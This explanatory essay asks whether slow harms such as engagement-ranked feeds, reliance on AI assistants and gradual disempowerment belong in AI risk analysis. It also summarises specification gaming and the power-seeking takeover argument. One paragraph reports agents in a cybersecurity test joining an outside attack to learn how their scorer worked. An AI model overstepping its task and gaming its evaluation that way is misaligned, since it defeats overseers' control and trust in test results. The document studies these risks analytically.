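# Which harms from technology beyond misaligned AI goals belong in AI risk analysis

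## What AI risk analysis studies, and three cases at its edge

AI risk analysis studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and what would reduce it. Its subjects range from chatbots that give wrong medical advice to future systems that might overpower the people who built them. The field developed around the danger that a capable system would pursue goals its developers or users did not intend, which researchers call misaligned goals. Many writers now ask whether the field should also cover slower harms from systems that do what their owners want, such as feeds that hold people's attention for hours or assistants that take over personal decisions.

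### Harm, risk and catastrophe

A harm is a setback to someone's life or interests, from a fatal injury to a lost job or several nights of poor sleep. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The simplest way to combine them is multiplication. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people gives ten expected deaths, the same as a certainty of ten deaths. This calculation works less well for the most severe harms, which may leave nobody to recover or learn from them, so the field has separate terms for the worst outcomes.

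Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm above some very high threshold, which different authors set differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sets it at about a tenth of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people today, with recovery still possible. Its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), is Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, where AGI means AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It gives no number and refers to harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

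A catastrophe must be permanent to count as existential. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction fits this definition, and so does a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if most people lived through it in reasonable health. Grey and Segerie list such a dictatorship among the possibilities.

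### How misaligned goals came to the centre

The worry is older than the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that plays a war game under rules that do not match what the country wants. The machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns.

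According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), sustained work on AI risk began in the mid-2000s and focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both thought the arrival of such a system could end human history. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues extended the subject to ordinary machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Engineers could test most of its five problems in a laboratory, including systems that cause damage while completing a task and systems that collect their reward without doing the job.

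Hadshar lays out the argument for existential risk in four steps. Some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity. Some of those will develop misaligned goals. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Their success will permanently disempower people, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Misaligned goals can arise in more than one way. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers wrote down, but that goal differs from the one they intended. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than racing to the finish. In goal misgeneralisation, the learned goal matches the intended one during training but differs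 from it in later use. Hadshar judged the evidence for specification gaming strong and the evidence for other kinds of misalignment weaker, and in 2023 knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power for misaligned ends.

In August 2026, the outside evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reports that about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

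This danger became central to the field partly because, if the four-step argument is right, nobody gets a second attempt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early research group quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), warned of systems with "incentives that catastrophically conflict with what we actually want" and concluded that the research had to start early. Technical researchers can also work on a misaligned goal directly, by testing and retraining the system that has it. By May 2023 hundreds of experts had signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

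These researchers call their goal alignment, a word with a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, called intent alignment, a system is aligned when it is trying to do what its operator (whoever sets its task) wants, whatever the results. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) uses this definition. Arbital's *AI alignment* gives the broad sense, in which the aim is AI such that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". Writers still dispute which sense the word should have.

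### Three cases

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano described the stereotypical misaligned system as one "working at cross purposes to humanity", in that it pursues paperclips while people want to flourish. None of the systems in the three cases below fits this description. The cases are deliberately simplified because real products usually mix these harms with ordinary faults.

Case 1 is a video feed run by a recommender system, which is software that chooses what a person sees. The system predicts how many minutes the viewer would watch each available video and puts the video with the highest prediction at the top. The company that runs the feed earns its money from advertisements and wants long viewing, so it told its engineers to rank by watch time, and they did. Most nights, one viewer opens the app after dinner, meaning to stay for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at one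 in the morning. She sleeps badly, sees less of her friends, and wishes she watched less.

She and other viewers like her bear the harm. The company intended them to watch for a long time, but it didn't intend to exhaust them. The model's predictions are accurate, nobody has broken into the system, and a more accurate model might keep her up even later. In the boat race, the designers wanted the race finished and used points as a proxy measure, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what people care about. The feed would be another example of specification gaming if the company wanted contented viewers and used watch time only because it was easy to count, but the company wants the watch time itself. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and the feed does what its developer intended. The words "or user" leave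 a little room to call it a malfunction, since the viewer intended to stop after ten minutes. But she never gave the system that instruction, and the app has no place to give it.

In case 2, the person who may be harmed is also the one instructing the AI. A man asks an AI assistant to write a message to his girlfriend. The message is better than he would have written himself, so he asks for the next one too. Over the following months he asks the assistant which of two jobs to take, whether to forgive his brother, and what to say to a friend whose father has died. He copies the words, follows the advice and is pleased with all of it. After a year, he could not easily say what he would have written or chosen on his own.

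He stands to lose autonomy, the ability to form his own judgements and act on his own values. His girlfriend also has a complaint, because she thinks he wrote the messages himself. Whether he is worse off is debatable. People have always gone to friends, priests and lawyers for words and advice, and he would say he is better off. He wanted good messages and sensible decisions, and the company that built the assistant wanted to be useful to him. The assistant did not lie to him, flatter him or push him towards anything, and by Christiano's definition it is clearly aligned.

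Something close to case 2 already happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and received finished messages, complete with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. The researchers mostly measured the potential for this sort of harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a person did next, and they found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Some who had sent the assistant's drafts later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The real conversations are less clear-cut than case 2, because in some of them the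 assistant also flattered people or confirmed false beliefs, which are faults that existing categories already cover.

In case 3, the harm comes from many institutions replacing their staff with AI, so there is no single system to examine. A delivery firm replaces its planners with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors do the same or lose their customers. A bank follows, then a tax office, then a newspaper and a ministry. Each AI system does what the firm or agency running it asks, and would stop if told to. But the public had influence over these institutions partly because they needed people to run them. Staff could strike or resign, and an official could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. An institution that runs without staff has much less reason to care what anyone thinks. After enough such replacements, the economy and the state still function, but the public has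 little say in what they work towards.

Kulveit and colleagues put forward an argument of this kind in 2025, usually called gradual disempowerment. In Sharma and colleagues' summary, AI outcompetes people for roles in the economy and in culture, and as people become less central to those systems, they become less able to keep them in line with human values. Nearly everyone loses in the end, probably including the managers who made the decisions. They intended lower costs and quicker service, and nobody intended the combined result. A firm that kept its staff would have lost business without changing the outcome. Each AI system works, so an engineer could not find the fault by inspecting any one of them.

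Case 3 is a forecast, while the other two cases describe things people can already observe. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, so the process, if it has begun at all, had not got far by the start of 2026. It would end in permanent human disempowerment, which is also the last step in the argument that Hadshar reviews, but it would do so without misaligned goals and without any AI system seeking power.

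### Two questions

Do harms like these belong in AI risk analysis? And are they alignment problems?

Whether a harm belongs in AI risk analysis is a separate question from whether the AI system involved is misaligned. The first question is about what the field should measure and try to prevent, and writers apply various tests to it, most obviously severity. The second is about the cause of the harm, which affects what can fix it. Risk analysis can cover the viewer's lost sleep in case 1 even if the video feed is doing what the company wants. Retraining may help when a model has the wrong goal, but it won't help this viewer as long as the company wants the goal the model has.

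Someone who uses "alignment" in the broad sense can answer yes to both. If alignment means that running a system leads to good outcomes for people, then a feed that keeps a viewer awake at one in the morning against her wishes is to that extent misaligned, even if it faithfully follows the company's instructions. The boat that went round in circles, by contrast, was plainly misaligned but hurt nobody, so an analyst of catastrophic risk would care about it only as a warning.

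A harm can also belong in AI risk analysis without being an alignment failure, as is the case with misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do damage. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the view that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but also argues that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. An AI that helps its user build a weapon may be doing exactly what the user asked, but that is little reason to exclude weapons from AI risk analysis.

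Shah and colleagues also count harms like the one in case 3 as AI risks but not as misalignment. Their four areas of risk are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They use "misalignment" only for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and acknowledge that other writers use the word more broadly. Structural risks, which include gradual disempowerment, are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. They leave structural risks out of their technical plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

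Bengio and colleagues treat the assistant in case 2 similarly. They put loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, next to the effects of AI on jobs.

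## The tests writers use to include or exclude a harm

Shah et al. and Bengio et al. both sort harms by what causes them. Other writers ask how bad the harm is, whether people could recover from it, how strong the evidence is, and whether AI adds anything to a harm that older technology already caused. Each question can serve as a test for what belongs in AI risk analysis, although writers seldom state it as one. The tests give different results for many of the slower harms, so the choice of test can determine whether anyone studies them.

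### Cause

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. They argued that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, such as a faulty system or a bad user, and away from the conditions that led up to it. They added a third category, structure, for harms that arise because AI changes the incentives people face. For example, if AI makes hidden nuclear missiles and submarines easier to find, a country that relies on them for deterrence may fear losing its power to retaliate. It may then become readier to strike first in a crisis, even though nobody has misused the AI and it has not malfunctioned.

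Under this rule, a harm would belong in AI risk analysis if it comes from an accident, from misuse, or from the way AI changes incentives, which makes it structural. The rule excludes very little and is mainly useful for suggesting a remedy. Case 3, where institutions replace their staff, is plainly structural. The video feed in case 1 is mostly structural too, since a company that let its viewers stop watching at bedtime would lose advertising money to one that didn't. The man in case 2 is harder to place because his assistant works, he means no harm, and no competitor forces him to use it. His case would become structural if everyone around him sent polished messages and his own began to look careless.

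Some schemes include harms that involve human agency. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one that sorts global catastrophes partly by whose agency is involved: a human's, an AI's, that of a human and an AI in relation to each other, that of many agents, or nobody's.

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of AI risks for India's public digital services, uses a much narrower test by cause. It counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Caste discrimination by a lending model qualifies, because developers could retrain the model on better data. Cognitive atrophy, labour market disruption and digital addiction go into a separate category of systemic risks, which "cannot be solved through technical iteration alone". Aggarwal and colleagues describe these as among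 the most existential threats from AI, but leave them out because the catalogue is for problems that engineers can fix.

The video feed shows a difficulty with this rule. A version that ranked videos by something other than watch time, or that stopped at eleven, might well let the viewer sleep. Engineers could build it, but the company doesn't want it. The feed therefore meets the rule as written, yet the paper excludes digital addiction. Two of the paper's other examples support opposite answers for the feed, which lacks a guardrail but also performs as designed. The paper counts malicious deepfakes as a safety risk, even though users make them on purpose, because a better design would have had guardrails. It excludes the deliberate use of autonomous weapons because those systems perform exactly as designed.

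### Severity and irreversibility

Under the severity test, a harm belongs if its worst plausible outcome passes some threshold. Grey and Segerie's threshold for catastrophe is a tenth of humanity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set theirs at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy or privacy. Laws and company policies use thresholds of their own. Estimates of catastrophic risk differ widely under different thresholds. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The definition may explain only part of the gap, because different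 people made the two sets of estimates.

A severity rule must also specify whether to add up small harms to many people. If 100 million viewers each lose some sleep, an analyst can count this as 100 million small harms, none of which passes the threshold, or as one large harm that might. Public health officials usually add such harms up, as they do with air pollution. The argument about accumulative risk concerns a separate question, whether small harms can also combine into something worse than their sum.

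Under the irreversibility test, a harm belongs if people could not recover from it. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which Hadshar uses, is the strictest version because the loss must be permanent. A milder version requires only that the harm be much harder to undo later than to prevent now. Several experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey used this reasoning. One wrote that overreliance on AI "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and would be extremely difficult to reverse once institutions had built it in. Another expected society to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

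If a slow harm will be hard to reverse, that is a reason to study it before it becomes severe. But reversibility can't be the only test, because being hard to reverse makes a change worse only if the change was bad to begin with. People can't easily give up electricity or running water, and few would call that dependence a catastrophe. The test also gives different answers for different people. The man in case 2 wrote his own messages for years and could probably start again, whereas a child who grew up with the assistant would have no earlier habit to return to.

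### Evidence

Some writers include a harm only if someone has observed it or if present systems give good grounds to expect it. Aggarwal and colleagues used this test to build their catalogue. They collected documented cases, mainly from education and lending, and grouped them by how they failed into 37 classes of risk. In one case, a bank's chatbot invents loan terms and leaves customers with surprise charges. In another, a government lesson stream stalls because a village has poor bandwidth.

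They then excluded six possibilities as too speculative given how India now uses AI. One is the "long-term erosion of human cognition", by which they mean a decline over decades in collective memory, problem-solving or critical reasoning as people hand mental work to AI. Another is a net loss of jobs across the economy. The list also includes superintelligent systems that escape human oversight, and systems that seize vital resources while pursuing a badly specified goal. A strict demand for evidence therefore excludes the field's traditional subject, misaligned AI, along with the slower harms.

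It also leaves in some harms that resemble case 2. The catalogue's entry on overreliance gives the example of lawyers who may lose their skill in legal reasoning if they leave it to a chatbot. The catalogue also lists educational apps that hook pupils with casino-like rewards, which comes close to case 1. The lawyer example rests on a warning from experts rather than a measured loss of skill, so the catalogue does not hold every entry to the same standard. In practice, Aggarwal and colleagues include a harm when it affects particular people now and exclude the same harm when it is spread across a society over several decades.

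Other taxonomies apply an evidence test without stating it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions classifications built from existing incidents, which usually have a date and a victim. Such classifications can include car crashes, which produce reports, but can miss harms that nobody reports, such as a viewer staying up too late or a tax office needing fewer clerks.

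Demanding evidence keeps out guesswork and gives regulators something to act on. The objection to it is strongest when a harm is slow and hard to reverse, because the harm may be beyond repair by the time the evidence is good. Aggarwal and colleagues make part of this objection themselves, noting that insurers can predict car accidents from past frequencies but nobody can do this for many AI failures, and that analysts must still assess how severe those failures could be.

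### What AI adds

People worried about lost sleep, weakened memory and unearned eloquence long before AI, so another test is to compare the world with AI to the world without it and count only the difference. An anonymous expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey complained that the questions left unclear whether harm meant something absolute or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo".

Whether a test counts only losses or the net result can completely change which harms qualify. Another expert on the panel imagined a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, who spend one year out of work because of AI. Their lost wages come to $100 billion, enough to reach the survey's catastrophic level, yet society as a whole could be much better off. Counting only losses makes almost any large economic change look like a catastrophe, but counting only the net result hides what happened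 to the engineers.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) compares AI with older tools in more detail. A calculator also takes over mental work, but it seems to do little or no damage to the abilities of adults who already know arithmetic. Researchers still disagree about phones and search engines. Some think heavy use weakens memory and attention, while others regard a reliable tool as an extension of the mind. An AI assistant takes over far more kinds of tasks than a calculator, from writing essays to giving advice about a marriage. Compulsive use is also familiar from gaming and social media, which people find rewarding and use to escape stress. According to the paper, chatbots differ from these because people come to treat them as human.

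The result of this test depends on what the technology is compared with. Television schedulers also tried to keep people watching, but a video feed adds a prediction about the individual viewer, updated with every video. Compared with a book, the feed adds much more. A familiar kind of harm can also occur on a new scale. People have always written love letters for others, but few could have afforded to hire someone to write every message.

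### The three cases

The table applies the five tests to the cases, and several of the entries are judgements that a reasonable reader could dispute.

| Test | Case 1: the video feed | Case 2: the assistant | Case 3: institutions without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: is it an accident, misuse or structural? | Structural, through competition for viewers | No clear fit | Structural |
| Severity: could it pass a catastrophic threshold? | Only if small harms add up across many people | Only if small harms add up across many people | Yes |
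| Irreversibility: would recovery be impossible or very hard? | Probably not | Unclear; an adult could practise again | Yes, if the argument is right |
| Evidence: has anyone observed it? | Yes | In part; people use assistants this way, but lasting loss is harder to show | No, it is a forecast |
| Added by AI: is it worse than with older technology? | In part | In part | Yes; earlier machines still needed many people to run them |

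None of the cases passes every test. Case 3 does best on severity and irreversibility, and case 1 does best on evidence. Case 2 does not clearly pass any test, which may help explain why writers disagree about it so much.

An analyst who requires a harm to pass all five tests would exclude all three cases, and probably also a takeover by misaligned AI, since nobody has observed one. Requiring only one pass would let in nearly every harm. A more sensible approach is to weigh the results of the tests. Weak evidence then lowers the probability an analyst assigns to a harm but doesn't exclude it, and a forecast harm with enormous stakes can still outrank a well-documented nuisance. However, the probabilities for harms like case 3 are largely guesswork.

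### How broad surveys choose

Slattery and colleagues avoided most of these decisions when they compiled the MIT AI Risk Repository, the largest survey of AI risks. This public database collects risks from other people's lists, so it includes a harm if a suitable published framework names it. By 2026 they had gathered 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, up from 43 frameworks in an earlier version, and sorted most of the risks into 24 kinds under seven headings. The count reflects what people who write about AI risk have thought worth listing, not how likely or severe those risks are.

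Two of the 24 kinds, both under human–computer interaction, come close to case 2. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines both. "Overreliance and unsafe use" means that people trust or depend on AI too much, including emotionally, in ways that can weaken their autonomy and social ties. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" means that people delegate key decisions to AI, or have less control because AI makes the decisions. They may end up disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled".

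The other cases fit less neatly. None of the 24 kinds is about captured attention. The feed could go under either of the two just described, and one expert who rated loss of human agency for Saeri and colleagues mentioned "cheap attention capture" as a source of frequent minor harm. Case 3 is spread over at least four kinds: loss of human agency, centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and competitive dynamics. This matters when someone uses the categories to rank risks, because a danger split among four kinds may rank lower under each than it would as a single item.

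The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is more selective than the repository but still includes human autonomy. Its definition of risk sets no minimum for probability or severity, so a likely but moderate harm can qualify. The report and *ASTRA* both cover people who rely too much on AI today, so they disagree less than their headings suggest.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

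Saeri and colleagues asked experts which of the repository's 24 kinds of risk they consider most important. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

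The study measured importance by severity and by concern. To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, and again assuming that organisations and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Experts rated severity only for the kinds of risk they said they knew about, so each kind had between 34 and 163 raters. To measure concern, the study had every expert look at all 24 kinds and pick up to three that worried them most.

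Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks shared the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. Centralisation of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Experts also chose weapons and cyberattacks most often as a concern (26.8%). Overreliance ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

Loss of human agency was in neither top five, so its mean severity was at most 3.44 and at most 21.6% of experts chose it. Assuming pragmatic precautions, the experts' average estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 was between 5% and 10%, compared with 9% for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. So, at least with precautions, these experts did not rate the field's traditional danger far above loss of agency. The raters were 127 people who claimed expertise on loss of agency and 125 who claimed it on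 misaligned goals. One expert gave loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophe with business as usual and 5% with precautions, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason.

Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why overreliance worries people more than its severity score suggests. Experts on other subjects may have voted for it because it is familiar and easy to picture, or the severity scale may not have measured what worried them.

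There is good reason to doubt that the scale captures all the harm from overreliance. It covers ten areas: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Overreliance counts when it leads to harm in one of these areas. Experts mentioned suicides linked to the use of AI as a therapist, and lawyers who submitted invented citations to a court, which one expert thought could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. Case 3 could reach the top of the scale, because the catastrophic level for democratic norms includes "authoritarian lock-in". But no area covers time, skills, friendships or changes in what a person values, so the scale would miss any such harm to the man in case 2, who has lost no money, suffered no injury and kept all his rights.

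The scale can rate lost sleep very differently depending on whether it is treated as a physical harm or measured in money. As a physical harm, it would be a minor injury at most, which the scale rates as negligible without specifying how many people are affected. But if ten million tired viewers each lose $50 worth of work in a year, the total is $500 million, which the scale rates as severe, one level below catastrophic.

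The five-year limit also puts slow harms at a disadvantage. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because people would neglect it during those five years, which might also be the last good chance to prevent the worst outcomes. An expert can consistently worry about such a harm now and still give it a low severity score for the period before 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social change.

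The ranking also looks more precise than it is. The top five risks lie within 0.05 points of one another, and typical scores cluster around the middle level, so risks several places apart may have similar scores. The experts were probably more worried than most people in their field, since some nominated themselves and all rated their own specialities. They gave each of the 24 kinds of risk, including toxic content, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Overreliance ranked twentieth, which is some evidence that it will not soon kill large numbers of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but little evidence about how it affects people's skills and judgement.

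### What researchers and companies study

The experts answered questions about what matters, while Chalkidis and Søgaard looked at what researchers and companies work on. They were interested in two harms from relying too much on AI assistants: deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise, and addiction.

Researchers began with the technical documents that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, published with their models between 2022 and 2025. They searched these for keywords and read the matching passages to check what the words meant there. The developers had been concerned about discrimination and hate speech from the start, and gave more attention to cybersecurity and weapons in the last two years. They gave very little attention to deskilling and addiction.

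They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers published since 2022 at the leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Of the roughly 18,000 papers published in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety in some form. Ten concerned harms to thinking or mental health, and none was about deskilling. The whole search found only two papers on addiction.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. Companies work first on what the law requires, and then on what makes customers comfortable with the product. An assistant that encouraged people to use it less would reduce the company's traffic. Some harms are also much easier to identify. A tester can recognise a racist sentence in a single answer, whereas the harm in case 2 would show only across months of conversations, if at all. Researchers who need to publish choose problems on which they can make quick progress,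 such as hate speech, for which datasets already exist. Universities tend to follow the companies, which have the computing power and hire many of the best people. This list is plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say it rests heavily on their own perception, and they did not test it.

When a harm is left out because it is hard to identify, the evidence test is excluding it, even though nobody chose to apply that test. If researchers mostly study harms they can detect in a single output, harms that develop over months will continue to lack evidence, and a catalogue that requires evidence will continue to omit them.

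The figure of ten papers is approximate. Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many papers to check the matches by hand, and they present the result as a general trend. A keyword search misses any paper that uses other words. Their terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so an abstract about students who "learn less" with an AI tutor would not match. Their terms for addiction included "dopamine" and "dependence" but not "engagement" or "watch time", which a paper on case 1 would probably use. The search may also have counted irrelevant papers, because "dependence" is a common term in statistics. Still, these harms would look well covered only if the search had missed hundreds of papers.

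The choice of conferences also affects the count, because much of the research on deskilling appears elsewhere, including studies that Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss from a medical journal and a conference on human–computer interaction. Their count shows neglect by technical AI researchers, who are best placed to change how the systems behave, rather than by science as a whole. It also can't show that work on misaligned goals has crowded out research on these harms, because they did not count papers on misaligned goals separately. The topics they compared were mostly offensive or illegal content, discrimination, factual errors and malicious use.

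## Attention: systems that rank content by engagement

The video feed in case 1 ranks by watch time alone. Most large feeds combine many measures of user activity, or engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Vendrov and Nixon observe in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that companies tune the most popular feeds for metrics that are easy to measure and improve.

### How a feed chooses

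In August 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published the working code and settings of its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, follows a single request from start to finish. When a user opens the app, the software collects a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how likely she is to like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it, and how many seconds she will spend on it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

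score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction, such as a 3% chance of a reply, and each w is the weight for that action. The model learns to make the predictions from records of what users did. People at the company choose the weights, which is how the company's aims enter the formula.

Several rules then adjust the scores. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. The software selects 50 posts and shows about 35 of them after later checks remove the rest.

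A user's recent activity affects which candidates the software collects, and engineers retrain the model on records of such activity. If the viewer in case 1 watches a nine-minute video at midnight, the log records the nine minutes but not her wish to be asleep, so the next version of the model can learn only that she watches such videos at midnight.

These were some of X's weights in the August release:

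| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian account of the release, explains that the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like. With a small weight, reports would barely affect the ranking.

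Suppose the model compares a friend's holiday photo with an angry post about politics. It gives the photo a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Counting only these three actions, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. The angry post has a 2% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so it scores 0.01 + 0.25 − 0.117, or about 0.143. It ranks above the photo even though the user is one-fifth as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If the chance of a report rose to 0.1%, the angry post would score only 0.026 and rank below the photo. The company can also change the weight of each action in an afternoon, which can determine whether the formula promotes or buries a quarrel.

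Companies change these weights. In Twitter's first code release in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University. In the 2026 table, a reply counts as much as five reposts. Writing about the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the formula the most important part of the release, but warned that outsiders could not infer a feed's effects from it. Those effects depend on how users and the ranking influence each other, which researchers have to study by experiment.

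### Why a company may ignore ratings

A company could add people's considered opinions to the score. Imagine a feed that predicts how long a viewer will watch each video and how she would rate it the next day, on a scale from 0 to 10. Video A has 9 minutes of predicted watch time and a predicted rating of 2. Video B has 4 minutes and a rating of 8. The company ranks them by

score = minutes + w × rating

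A scores 9 + 2w and B scores 4 + 8w, so B scores higher when 6w is greater than 5, or when w exceeds 5/6. A leads by 10 to 8 when w is 0.5, and B leads by 12 to 11 when w is 1. The weight is the number of minutes the company will give up for one more point of satisfaction. Choosing B over A means giving up five minutes to gain six points.

If a minute of viewing brings in one cent of advertising revenue, showing B first costs the company five cents. If the company makes 100 million such choices a day, it loses $5 million a day, a loss that a competitor that kept w at zero would avoid.

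There are more innocent reasons for a low w. Every viewer produces watch time, but few answer surveys. Milli, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so engagement remains the main target for ranking. A model trained on only a few ratings will also predict them badly, and giving a bad prediction a large weight can make a feed worse by anyone's standard. Finally, a two-week test will show lost watch time, but it may take a year for viewers who feel better about the product to become measurably more loyal.

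Zero is still not obviously the best choice for the company, because people who regret the time they spend on the app may eventually delete it. Some platforms have adjusted their rankings for accuracy, diversity or well-being, usually by building a classifier for one problem at a time.

### Three complaints about attention

Critics of engagement ranking make at least three complaints. The first is that people spend time on feeds that they later wish they had spent elsewhere. The second is that feeds weaken the ability to concentrate, even when people are off their phones. The third is that feeds distort people's sense of what matters by making some events and opinions look larger or more common than they are. Evidence for one complaint is often poor evidence for another. The viewer in case 1, for example, regrets her time, but she may concentrate well at work and have a sound view of the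 world.

James Williams, a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, treats all of these as losses of attention in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). He defines attention broadly and describes it as three kinds of light. The spotlight is the ability to do what one has set out to do, such as going to bed after ten minutes on a feed. Starlight is the ability to keep to longer-term goals and be the person one wants to be. Daylight is the ability to work out what one's goals and values should be. A feed that delays the viewer's bedtime dims her spotlight. If she drifts away from her friends over several years, she loses starlight, and if she can no longer say what she would rather be doing, she also loses daylight.

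This account explains why critics care about minutes that each look trivial, but it is too broad. If attention includes the capacity to choose one's values, almost any bad influence on a person counts as harm to attention, and it is hard to say what measurement would show that a feed had done no harm.

Other philosophers claim, more narrowly, that paying attention well is a moral skill. They judge it by what a person attends to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. Someone might care deeply about a depressed friend yet be more likely to click on a story about a forgotten celebrity than on the friend's posts about her divorce. A feed tuned for engagement will tend to show the celebrity story. Even if it shows the friend's posts, something is wrong if the user thinks of her only when they appear, because a good friend would also notice her silence.

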